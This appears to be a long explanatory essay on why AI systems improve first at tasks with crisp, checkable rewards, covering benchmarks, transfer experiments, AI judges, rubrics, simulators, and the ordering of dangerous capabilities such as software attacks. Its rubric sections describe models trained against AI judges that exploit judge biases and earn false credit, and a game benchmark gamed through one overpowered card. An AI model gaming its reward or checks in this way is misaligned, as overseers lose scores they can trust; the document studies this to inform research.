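The fairest test of the objection is to have people grade everything, and something close to this happened in 2025. A Google AI system earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human judges scored it by the same process they used for the students. The Epoch AI podcast cites this as a model of human-judged benchmarking. A few months later, experts rated the best model's office documents as good as a professional's or better nearly half the time, and human graders accepted only 2.5% of the freelance projects attempted by the best agent on the Remote Labor Index. Automatic scoring can't have produced this order, since people graded all three kinds of work.

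The lead of mathematics is real, but GDPval suggests that it is smaller than the most famous benchmarks imply. Models have improved early and quickly, even without a verifier, on work that a competent person can judge in an hour or so. They lag more clearly when the work has many parts that must all be right, or when it calls for judgment about what the client needs.

It is much less certain that hard-to-check skills improve more slowly once they start to improve. METR's maintainer study offers only weak evidence that they do, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose very fast. There is also no common scale for comparing the rates. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for freelance work and found that success did not become less likely as projects got longer, so a doubling time for the horizon would have no meaning. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which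 a professional can do quickly, but they finished some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

Slow and contested work is almost never measured. No benchmark measures a school policy's results after six years or settles what the policy should have achieved. Models could be improving at such work without anyone being able to prove it. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, offers indirect evidence against large hidden gains. In 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer graduate-level science questions to affect the economy much more than such systems did. If models had been gaining equally in all the skills nobody was scoring, employers should have noticed. But Burnham replies that the effects already look large, given the investment and revenue that AI has attracted, and companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology. The lack of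 a visible boom is therefore only modest evidence against hidden progress.

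## Could data, money or training effort explain the order better?

Mathematics leads even when people do all the grading, so measurement can't fully explain its lead. Crisp rewards and easily repeated attempts are one possible cause. But mathematics and programming also have huge written records, companies badly want good programmers, and neither subject needs a body. Any of these could produce much the same order, so we can best tell them apart in cases where they predict different orders.

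### Progress through human examples

Translation, speech recognition and image generation became good mainly through imitation. In the early 1990s, IBM researchers built a translation system from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recogniser from 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts. To train many image generators, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to predict the noise. After training on an enormous number of pictures, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. Music generators also learn from large collections of recordings.

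No program could reliably recognise a good result in any of the creative fields. Translation had BLEU, a measure from 2002 that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU gives a lower score to a good translation that uses different words, and researchers mostly used it to compare finished systems. Later neural systems trained by predicting the human translator's next word. A computer can calculate the prediction error exactly, so imitation has a crisp score of a kind. But that score measures resemblance to the examples, and a picture of a hand with six fingers can resemble photographs of hands very closely.

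These fields are exceptions to any theory in which only checkable tasks advance early. But examples alone don't explain the order, because it changed when developers began training models against automatic checks. In 2020, OpenAI found that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same model got about 9% of five-digit additions right. Addition was as easy to check then as it is now, but OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, and nothing comparable has happened in journalism.

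Formal proof is also a problem for the data explanation. Lean's mathematics library had roughly two million lines in 2025, which is tiny compared with the amount of ordinary prose on the internet, and the Riemann proof alone is more than eight times as long as the library. Models could also learn from ordinary mathematical writing, but a forecast based on the quantity of text would still have put essays well ahead of Lean.

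### Money and training effort

Laboratories would put a lot of effort into programming even if it were hard to check, because customers pay for it and the laboratories' own staff use it. Comparing two subjects that are both easy to check helps separate the effect of effort from that of checkability.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) makes this comparison by recalculating each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from only the mathematics benchmarks or only the software ones. The difficulty of each benchmark stays fixed in this step, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 therefore does as well at mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to.

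In most generations, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on software than their general level would predict, and lower on mathematics. Programs can check answers in both subjects, so checkability doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's emphasis on programming is a natural explanation, but the comparison doesn't test it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level in mathematics. Reasoning models have been gaining 14 points a year, so one point is less than a month of progress.

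The comparison measures Claude against other language models, and Epoch AI scales each subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. It therefore can't show whether AI in general improves faster at software than at mathematics. It is evidence that a company can change the order in which two checkable subjects improve, but not that effort can make up for having no way to check answers.

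Money alone explains parts of the order poorly. If it set the order, we would expect gains in management and nursing before pure mathematics, because those fields employ far more highly paid people and very few customers pay for proofs. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on self-driving cars and have vast amounts of human driving data to learn from. Yet self-driving, where practice is slow and dangerous, improved far more slowly than the other domains METR compared.

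Investment also depends partly on how easily results can be checked. If a million dollars of training produces a large improvement in code and a small one in legal advice, a sensible laboratory will spend the next million on code. Spending will then match progress, but that match alone doesn't show that spending explains why code improved faster. To separate the effects of spending and checkability, a laboratory would have to put equal effort into a checkable subject and a hard-to-check one, and no laboratory has published such an experiment.

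Andrej Karpathy's newer account includes both checkability and training effort. In a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, summarised in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he says that ability also depends on what the laboratories "happen to put into the mix". For example, GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5. The rules and scoring of chess hadn't changed, so on this account the improvement came from what OpenAI chose to train on.

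Another example is a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code but advises someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car behind. Anyone can see that the advice is wrong, so the problem can't be that nobody is able to check it. It seems more likely that few training tasks resemble this question. The same may be true of the poor quality of some AI-written code, since the summary suggests that nothing fundamental stops laboratories from training for taste.

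Training effort is hard to test as an explanation because companies rarely publish what they train on. If a model is good at something, people can always suppose that its developer trained it on similar tasks. The explanation is useful mainly when there is separate evidence about the training. There was such evidence for WeirdML, where progress may have failed to speed up because the format differed from recent training.

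### Skills that evolution refined

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that it would be easier to give computers adult reasoning than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought over perhaps a hundred thousand. The older skills feel effortless because so much of the brain is devoted to them. This argument, known as *Moravec's paradox*, implies that computers will prove theorems before they can do housework, regardless of how crisp the reward is for each.

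It gets that broad order right but some of the details wrong. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet neural networks passed a trained human's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test, in 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. Walking is also far older than folding laundry, but robots learned to walk well first because walking is easier to simulate.

Moravec's paradox may partly be about data. People rarely write down how they keep their balance or how hard they grip a cup, because they don't know, whereas chess players and mathematicians explain their reasoning in books. Vision improved quickly once researchers had more than a million labelled photographs to train on, even though evolution had spent far longer refining sight than abstract reasoning. Moravec's explanation still partly applies to robots, since people have often described their easiest physical skills least,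 but it adds little to a forecast that already accounts for examples and simulators.

### A board game that models did not learn

AI still lagged on some tasks that had a clear score and were easy to repeat. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported one such task, Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game about exploring a wilderness, played mostly with cards. The game has 21 objectives, and a digital version can restart whenever a game ends. Models played 10 or 30 times with the rulebook, a card database and a place to keep notes, and were told that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert's 20 objectives.

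The models did too little to avoid damage. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to damage and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Giving the models an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

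This apparent failure of practice, in a task made for practice, came under conditions very different from RL training. In RL training, every score changes the model's parameters, whereas they stay fixed throughout Epoch AI's test, EBR-bench. A lesson from the third game can reach the tenth only if the model writes it in its notes or keeps it in the summary that replaces an overlong conversation. The test also allowed far fewer attempts. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used about 160,000 times as many games as the longest of these tests.

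The models also had to discover which objectives counted, so the score was clear to the researchers but partly hidden from the models. EBR-bench therefore tests whether a finished model can learn during use, while the crisp-reward explanation is about how developers train the model. A direct test of that explanation would train a model on the game's score for many thousands of games. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that focused training would work and suspects that companies haven't made such games a priority.

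The original result is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now puts the best models' average performance above the median human's, with occasional scores at the level of the top player. The human scores come from 13 people who played under similar conditions for up to 60 hours. The change came with GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a report summary on the Epoch AI staff page *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of the strategy the test was supposed to measure.

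Because a higher score alone doesn't show that a model learned while playing, Epoch AI compares a run of ten games with a separate run of two, taking the better of the last two scores from each run. In July the difference was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Developers could train a model to learn from notes by letting it play a series of games and rewarding only the last.

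Slay the Spire, a better-known card game, has a similar history. Epoch AI reported in October that leading models, which could barely beat it months earlier, were winning over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid, made by ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, and have to work out how to win by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with the number a typical person needed. The games are simple software and the scoring is exact, but when they came out in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI.

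| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the later models, the standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

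Much of the early failure came from poor memory. OpenAI found that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

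An even larger gain came from changing how the models approached the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method reached 99% on the public games without further training. In effect, the models built their own simulator, which took little compute to run, and they had a clear pass-or-fail test of whether it reproduced the earlier screens.

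A low score on a checkable task can therefore come from the set-up around a model as well as from its training. By September, a better set-up could no longer fully explain the gains, since GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the standard one. When its earlier reasoning was kept, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It isn't publicly known how much the companies trained on similar games, so either checkability or training effort could explain the rise.

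### Trading has a clear score and a poor simulator

Each result in financial trading contains very little information about skill, even though trading seems to meet every condition. Profit is a number that can be checked against an account statement, the rewards are enormous, and decades of prices are available for practice.

Suppose a trader makes equal, independent bets at even odds and wins 51% of them. After *n* bets, chance alone moves the observed win rate by about 0.5/√*n*. The trader's one-percentage-point advantage is twice that size only after 10,000 bets, which takes about 40 years at one bet per trading day. Dice make backgammon results noisy too, but Tesauro could make TD-Gammon play another 10,000 games.

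Traders can't replay the market, so they usually test strategies on old prices. Suppose a program tries 1,000 worthless strategies on the same 10,000 past bets. The luckiest will probably win about 51.6% of them and look better than a strategy with a small real advantage. More computing power makes this problem worse because it lets the program try more strategies without adding any price history.

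Old prices also don't react to trades. In a real market, a large order moves the price against the buyer, and a profitable pattern tends to fade once other traders find it. A language model may also have read what happened next, so a test on last year's prices can measure its memory. Even real profits can mislead for a while, since someone who sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady income until there is a crash.

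The calculation suggests that machines should do best where trades are quick and numerous. At 1,000 independent bets a day, those 10,000 bets take ten days. Computers took over the business of constantly offering to buy and sell shares at slightly different prices long before anyone could show that computers were good at picking investments to hold for a decade. This evidence is only suggestive, because speed is itself an advantage in quick trading, and firms with a successful method have good reason to hide it.

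### Which explanation fits which case

The table shows whether each explanation, taken alone, would have led someone to expect the result.

| Case | Crisp reward and cheap simulation | Human examples | Money and training effort | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go beyond human level without human games | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Rapid progress in formal proof | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Early strength in translation and images | No | Yes | Yes | No |
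| Claude better at software than at mathematics | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Tesla's slow progress in self-driving | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Robots walking before they folded laundry | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Obscure board and puzzle games lagging until mid-2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast trading automated before long-term investing | Yes | No | No | No |

Counting the yeses would prove little, because most of these cases were chosen because they are awkward. The failures in the first column are more useful. In translation and images, people had already produced the training examples. In the obscure games, companies had probably done little training on the score, and the usual test set-ups made it hard for models to use their own experience.

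A crisp reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for early progress. Translation became useful without one, and a clear score did little for long-term investing because each result takes too long to arrive. Examples and money are only partly competing explanations, since examples can bring a model to its first successes and money pays for the attempts that follow. A crisp reward makes those attempts more productive, so it probably affects the order most where companies are already trying hard and human examples have begun to run out.

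## Does progress spread to tasks that are hard to check?

A crisp reward directly explains progress only on tasks that have one. AI could still improve at advice, research or management if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to them (*transfer*), or if developers find ways to score them. Developers would have to build a verifier for each of these hard-to-check skills unless transfer is strong enough to improve them with little extra work.

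### Why correlations can't settle it

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks. A value of 1 means the order is the same on both, and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank carries over to a different kind of test almost as well as to a similar one.

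This looks like strong transfer, but it could also arise because newer models tend to score higher on most tests. Suppose five old models and five new ones take two tests of unrelated skills, and every new model beats every old one on both. Even if the order within each group is random, the rank correlation between the tests will average 0.76. Epoch AI warns of this problem. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost anything. Some pairs of benchmarks may also share as few as five models, so one odd result can change the correlation a lot.

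In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

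Burnham looked for a difference by splitting the scores into statistically independent components. The largest accounted for about half of the variation and had a positive weight for every major benchmark, as a general ability would. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics scored highest on it, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

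In the deep world, training a model on proofs eventually improves its hard-to-check work, such as advice, but in the contingent world the model has to train on advice itself, and somebody has to score it. To find out which world we are in, researchers need to change the training and see which other tasks improve.

### An experiment on transfer

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a small Qwen model that had learned only to predict text and gave copies of it the same amount of RL, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a reference answer, or from a reward model that scored responses without one. Chat requests have no reference answers, so only the reward model could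 score them.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
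| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The conversation scores measure how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to another model's. Scores on mathematics and code rose by similar amounts whatever the training. The copy trained on chat scored only 0.6 points lower than the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier, although the verifier-trained copy did slightly better on the harder AIME problems (14.3% against 11.7%).

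Conversational performance depended much more on the training. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics, but 12.7 points when they covered many subjects. Correct answers to a competition problem differ little in quality, so a reward model adds little useful training signal there.

Training on mathematics with a verifier still improved conversation substantially, producing 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that came from training on chat and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. Some of this may just be a raw text predictor learning to give complete answers. More checkable data added little, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. With more chat data, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8% for 1,000 prompts to 61.2% for 5,000, although the larger set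 also came with more training steps.

The order of training mattered too. Training first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave the small model its best MATH-500 score, 83.2%. That model also scored 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. The main pattern held for a model twice the size. A second AI judge gave lower scores but the same ranking.

These results don't show that a reward model teaches mathematics as well as a verifier does. The experiments with random rewards showed that Qwen models can improve at mathematics under almost any reward, but none of the eight main runs used random rewards as a comparison. The training was also short and used single answers of limited length, with no multi-step tasks. It probably brought out mathematical ability the model already had, and a longer run would exhaust the gains available from that.

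The conversation results also need some caution, because the reward model and the AI judges both estimate which answer people would like. The copy trained on chat was therefore trained on something close to the test. It still led the copy trained on mathematics after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%), but a preferred answer isn't necessarily better advice.

The experiment fits a scenario between Burnham's two, in which training on checkable tasks improves open-ended work up to a point, but further improvement requires scoring the open-ended work itself.

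### AI judges

The simplest way to get such a score is to ask a capable model for one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports that three leading models agreed with human graders of medical and scientific answers about as well as human graders agree with each other. Smaller models are less reliable judges. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority verdict of the three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The larger GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% of both but cost much more to run.

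An AI judge also has biases that training can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of the answer's real quality, a bias and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers, flattery, and answers that claim to be correct. These repeatable errors do far more harm than the noise, as they do with an overoptimised reward model.

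### Rubrics

A rubric gives the judge a list of specific criteria to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label them by importance. One way to calculate the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a question about chest pain has three grading criteria. Telling the person to seek emergency care is essential (weight 1.0), listing the warning signs is important (0.7), and explaining the likely tests is optional (0.3). An answer that recommends emergency care and explains the tests but omits the warning signs scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 65%.

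On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. The best version showed the judge the rubric and had it choose an overall score instead of adding up the weights. Human knowledge still mattered, since in a smaller comparison the score was 35.9% when the rubric-writing model was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it wasn't. But GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to exploit its mistakes.

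Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often that happens. They took the criteria that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, newly marked as satisfied, and checked them with the three leading models. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often a criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit when the answer did only one. HealthBench scores peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of their gain. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores kept rising.

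A stronger judge couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. When the three leading models used the rubrics, they picked the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge over the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they picked the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer could mislead than to list what a good one should contain.

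*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. But it doesn't add criteria that the rubric's writer forgot.

### Proofs written for people

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded each one. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, only 26 of the 630 students did better.

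OpenAI presented its 2025 IMO gold result as progress on hard-to-check work. Alexander Wei, who led the effort, said that it required going beyond RL with clear-cut rewards (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). In the same collection, his colleague Noam Brown noted that an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, while an olympiad proof takes experts hours to grade. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team said they avoided Lean because far more of the world can be reasoned about informally than formally. They also reported that the model gave no answer to the sixth problem instead of making one up. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, wrote on X that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025).

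A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* objected that mathematical proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-check task. This is largely right, because although a proof takes a lot of work to check, competent graders usually agree about it and can do so the same day. OpenAI's result is good evidence that RL can work without an automatic checker, but weak evidence about tasks where results take years to judge or people disagree about the goal. OpenAI also gave few details of its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better way of scoring proofs.

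DeepSeek published its own method that November. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), then trained a verifier to predict those grades. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason, so they trained another model to check whether the faults it reported were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

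The model that wrote the proofs then had to grade its own work as well. Its reward was

0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets no reward. It can get 0.24 if it describes the proof's faults accurately, and it gets 1 if it writes a correct proof and recognises that it is correct. As the proofs became harder to grade, the developers ran the verifier many times on each one and kept the faults that repeated checks confirmed. This process replaced all human grading in the last two rounds of training.

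The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems it kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised them for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the final proofs. Without training to assess its own work, the proof writer tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Repeated checking can't catch a mistake that every check makes, which is a particular risk when the same model writes and checks the proofs.

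Learning to check may also help a model solve problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained only to judge their own answers solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and with shorter reasoning.

Research-level proofs have been harder to grade than competition ones. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their current work in February 2026, and experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a search through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. Experts found that AI had dealt with 13 of them, eight by locating a solution that was already published. Checking whether a result is new takes different work from checking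 whether it is true.

### Turning a question into something a program can check

Developers can also have a model translate a question into a formal language. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Sequent-Prover*. The model writes the problem as logical constraints, uses a program called Z3 to check whether they can all be true at once, and corrects its translation after seeing the result. Training raised a small model's accuracy across 37 benchmarks from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it got right on all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%.

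Like Lean, Z3 can't check whether the formal version matches the original question. If a contract allows returns within 30 days of delivery but the formal version counts from the order date, Z3's reasoning will be valid but based on the wrong deadline. Even in mathematics, the original question is sometimes unclear. An AI system proved a version of Erdős problem 728 in Lean, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the wording on the problem's website was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant.

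This approach also works only for problems that people can state formally. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) can include only conjectures that its builders can state using the definitions in Lean's library, or with short additions. No comparable library defines good management or a fair divorce settlement.

Office work is somewhere between easy and hard to check, because a program can inspect the files an agent produces. On 100 long office tasks, the *UI-Mate* agent fully completed 41.0% but made 76.9% of the possible progress on average. Much of the difficulty came from habits that the instructions left out, such as how a particular person names files. On 33 of the tasks, showing the agent one recording of the task being done raised full success from 17.2% to 35.4%. The agent could already do more of the work than its first score reflected, but it needed to know what the user wanted.

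### Practising in a simulated world

Learned simulators address a different problem, the resources needed to make each attempt. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model simulates the environment. When an agent runs a command or a web search, the model writes what a real computer or search engine might return.

To train agents to search, the developers had this model invent worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with made-up phones. A program computed the right answers from each world's database. Because the facts were fictional, an agent couldn't answer from memory or later confuse them with real ones.

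After practising only in these simulated worlds, an agent scored 50.3% on a test of collecting information from the real web, up from 34.0%. An agent that had practised with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The simulated search results were designed to leave out full answers, which taught the agent to open more pages, while the agent using real search learned to open fewer. A simulator can therefore be better for training than live search, because its builders can make it difficult in useful ways.

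Simulated practice can also be useless. On tasks across 32 software applications, the score went from 32.4% to 31.5% after ordinary simulated practice, because the simulator had too little information about each system's hidden state to respond realistically. With detailed descriptions and instructions for the simulator, the score rose to 36.1%.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research. A model predicts how proposed experiments will turn out, and researchers run a few of the most promising ones to correct its predictions. This works well when an experiment takes hours, but for preschool policy each correction would take more than a decade.

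### When early attempts are too poor to rank

The experiment in which 12 models tried to reproduce the same piece of research from 2018 shows in more detail how poor early attempts can make a task look impossible to check. The research used a game in which two players take turns revealing six pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. A small neural network then guesses the digit from those pixels alone. A correct reproduction had to include both the network and the game, and the experimenter listed 14 requirements for it.

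Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier. GPT-4 Turbo left empty placeholders where the difficult code should have been. GPT-4.1 and o3 got nearly everything right but made subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying player help its opponent.

As in the earlier example of a 200-step task, steady improvement on individual requirements can make the overall success rate jump suddenly. A model that independently meets each of the 14 requirements 80% of the time meets all of them in 4% of attempts. If it meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all of them in 49% of attempts.

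Even the detailed list would have been almost useless for ranking the oldest models' attempts, but it became a usable reward once models could produce partial solutions. But this was only one task. The experimenter could write the list because the original paper described what a correct result looked like, and no such list exists for a research idea that nobody has tried.

### Which hard tasks are yielding?

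AI is improving quickly at tasks that can be checked, but only with a lot of work. Olympiad proofs were in this group in 2025, and AI judges now do much of the grading that once required experts. Medical answers are improving too, but the gains are less clear-cut because training on a rubric can make answers more complete yet worse overall.

AI is making progress on tasks beyond the judge's competence where people can state the goal formally or break the checking into steps they can follow. People can do both for proofs, but in most other fields they still need an independent way to check whether the AI judge is right.

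Models are also getting better at contested tasks in a limited sense. Training with a reward model can teach them what most raters prefer, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

AI has progressed much less on tasks with slow results. Simulators help when there are good records to train them on or quick experiments to correct them, and a new school policy has neither. In research, models can increasingly reproduce known experiments, but judging which new ones are worth running still depends on results that arrive late, in alignment research as in other fields. There is no evidence yet that any of these methods can replace a test that is too dangerous to run.

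AI will therefore probably improve next at the hard-to-check tasks where an expert can judge the result in an afternoon and explain the verdict. Developers need that explanation to write a rubric or train a judge model, but for many strategic decisions even experts can't give one until years later.

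## Which dangerous capabilities should come first, and did they?

Some skills that AI gains from training could enable severe harm. Researchers often discuss four of these *dangerous capabilities*: attacking software, automating AI research, helping make biological weapons, and persuading people on a mass scale. AI research is on the list because automating it could speed up the other three. If crisp rewards and easily repeated attempts largely determine what AI learns first, they should also help predict which of these dangers arrives first.

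| Capability | Crispness of the score | Cost of an attempt | Does a simulation hold in the real task? | Predicted place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software | High, because an attack works or fails | Low | Very well for a copy of the same program, less well for a defended network | First |
| Automating AI research | High for a measured experiment, low for the choice of what to study | From a few dollars to many millions | Partly, because small experiments don't always predict large ones | Second |
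| Mass persuasion | Moderate, because an opinion rating is a number but may not predict behaviour | Several minutes of a person's time | Unknown for listeners played by an AI | Third |
| Helping to make biological weapons | High for many laboratory steps | Days or weeks of skilled work | Poorly | Last |

The first and last places are fairly clear, but the middle two could easily swap. An experiment on a neural network can run overnight without anyone's cooperation, which favours AI research, but a serious experiment can cost far more than a conversation. If the thesis is right, AI should also improve early at running experiments with measured results and late at choosing what to study.

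### Attacking software

A security test doesn't need to simulate the outside world, because a copy of a program has the same flaws as the original. Testers can hide a secret string in the copy and give the AI model credit only if it returns the string. If an attempt breaks the copy, they restart it. Apart from formal proof and board games, few tasks come closer to being both clearly scored and easy to simulate.

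The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

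Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate Lyptus Research study, which involved ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The time horizons of the newest models are much less certain. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

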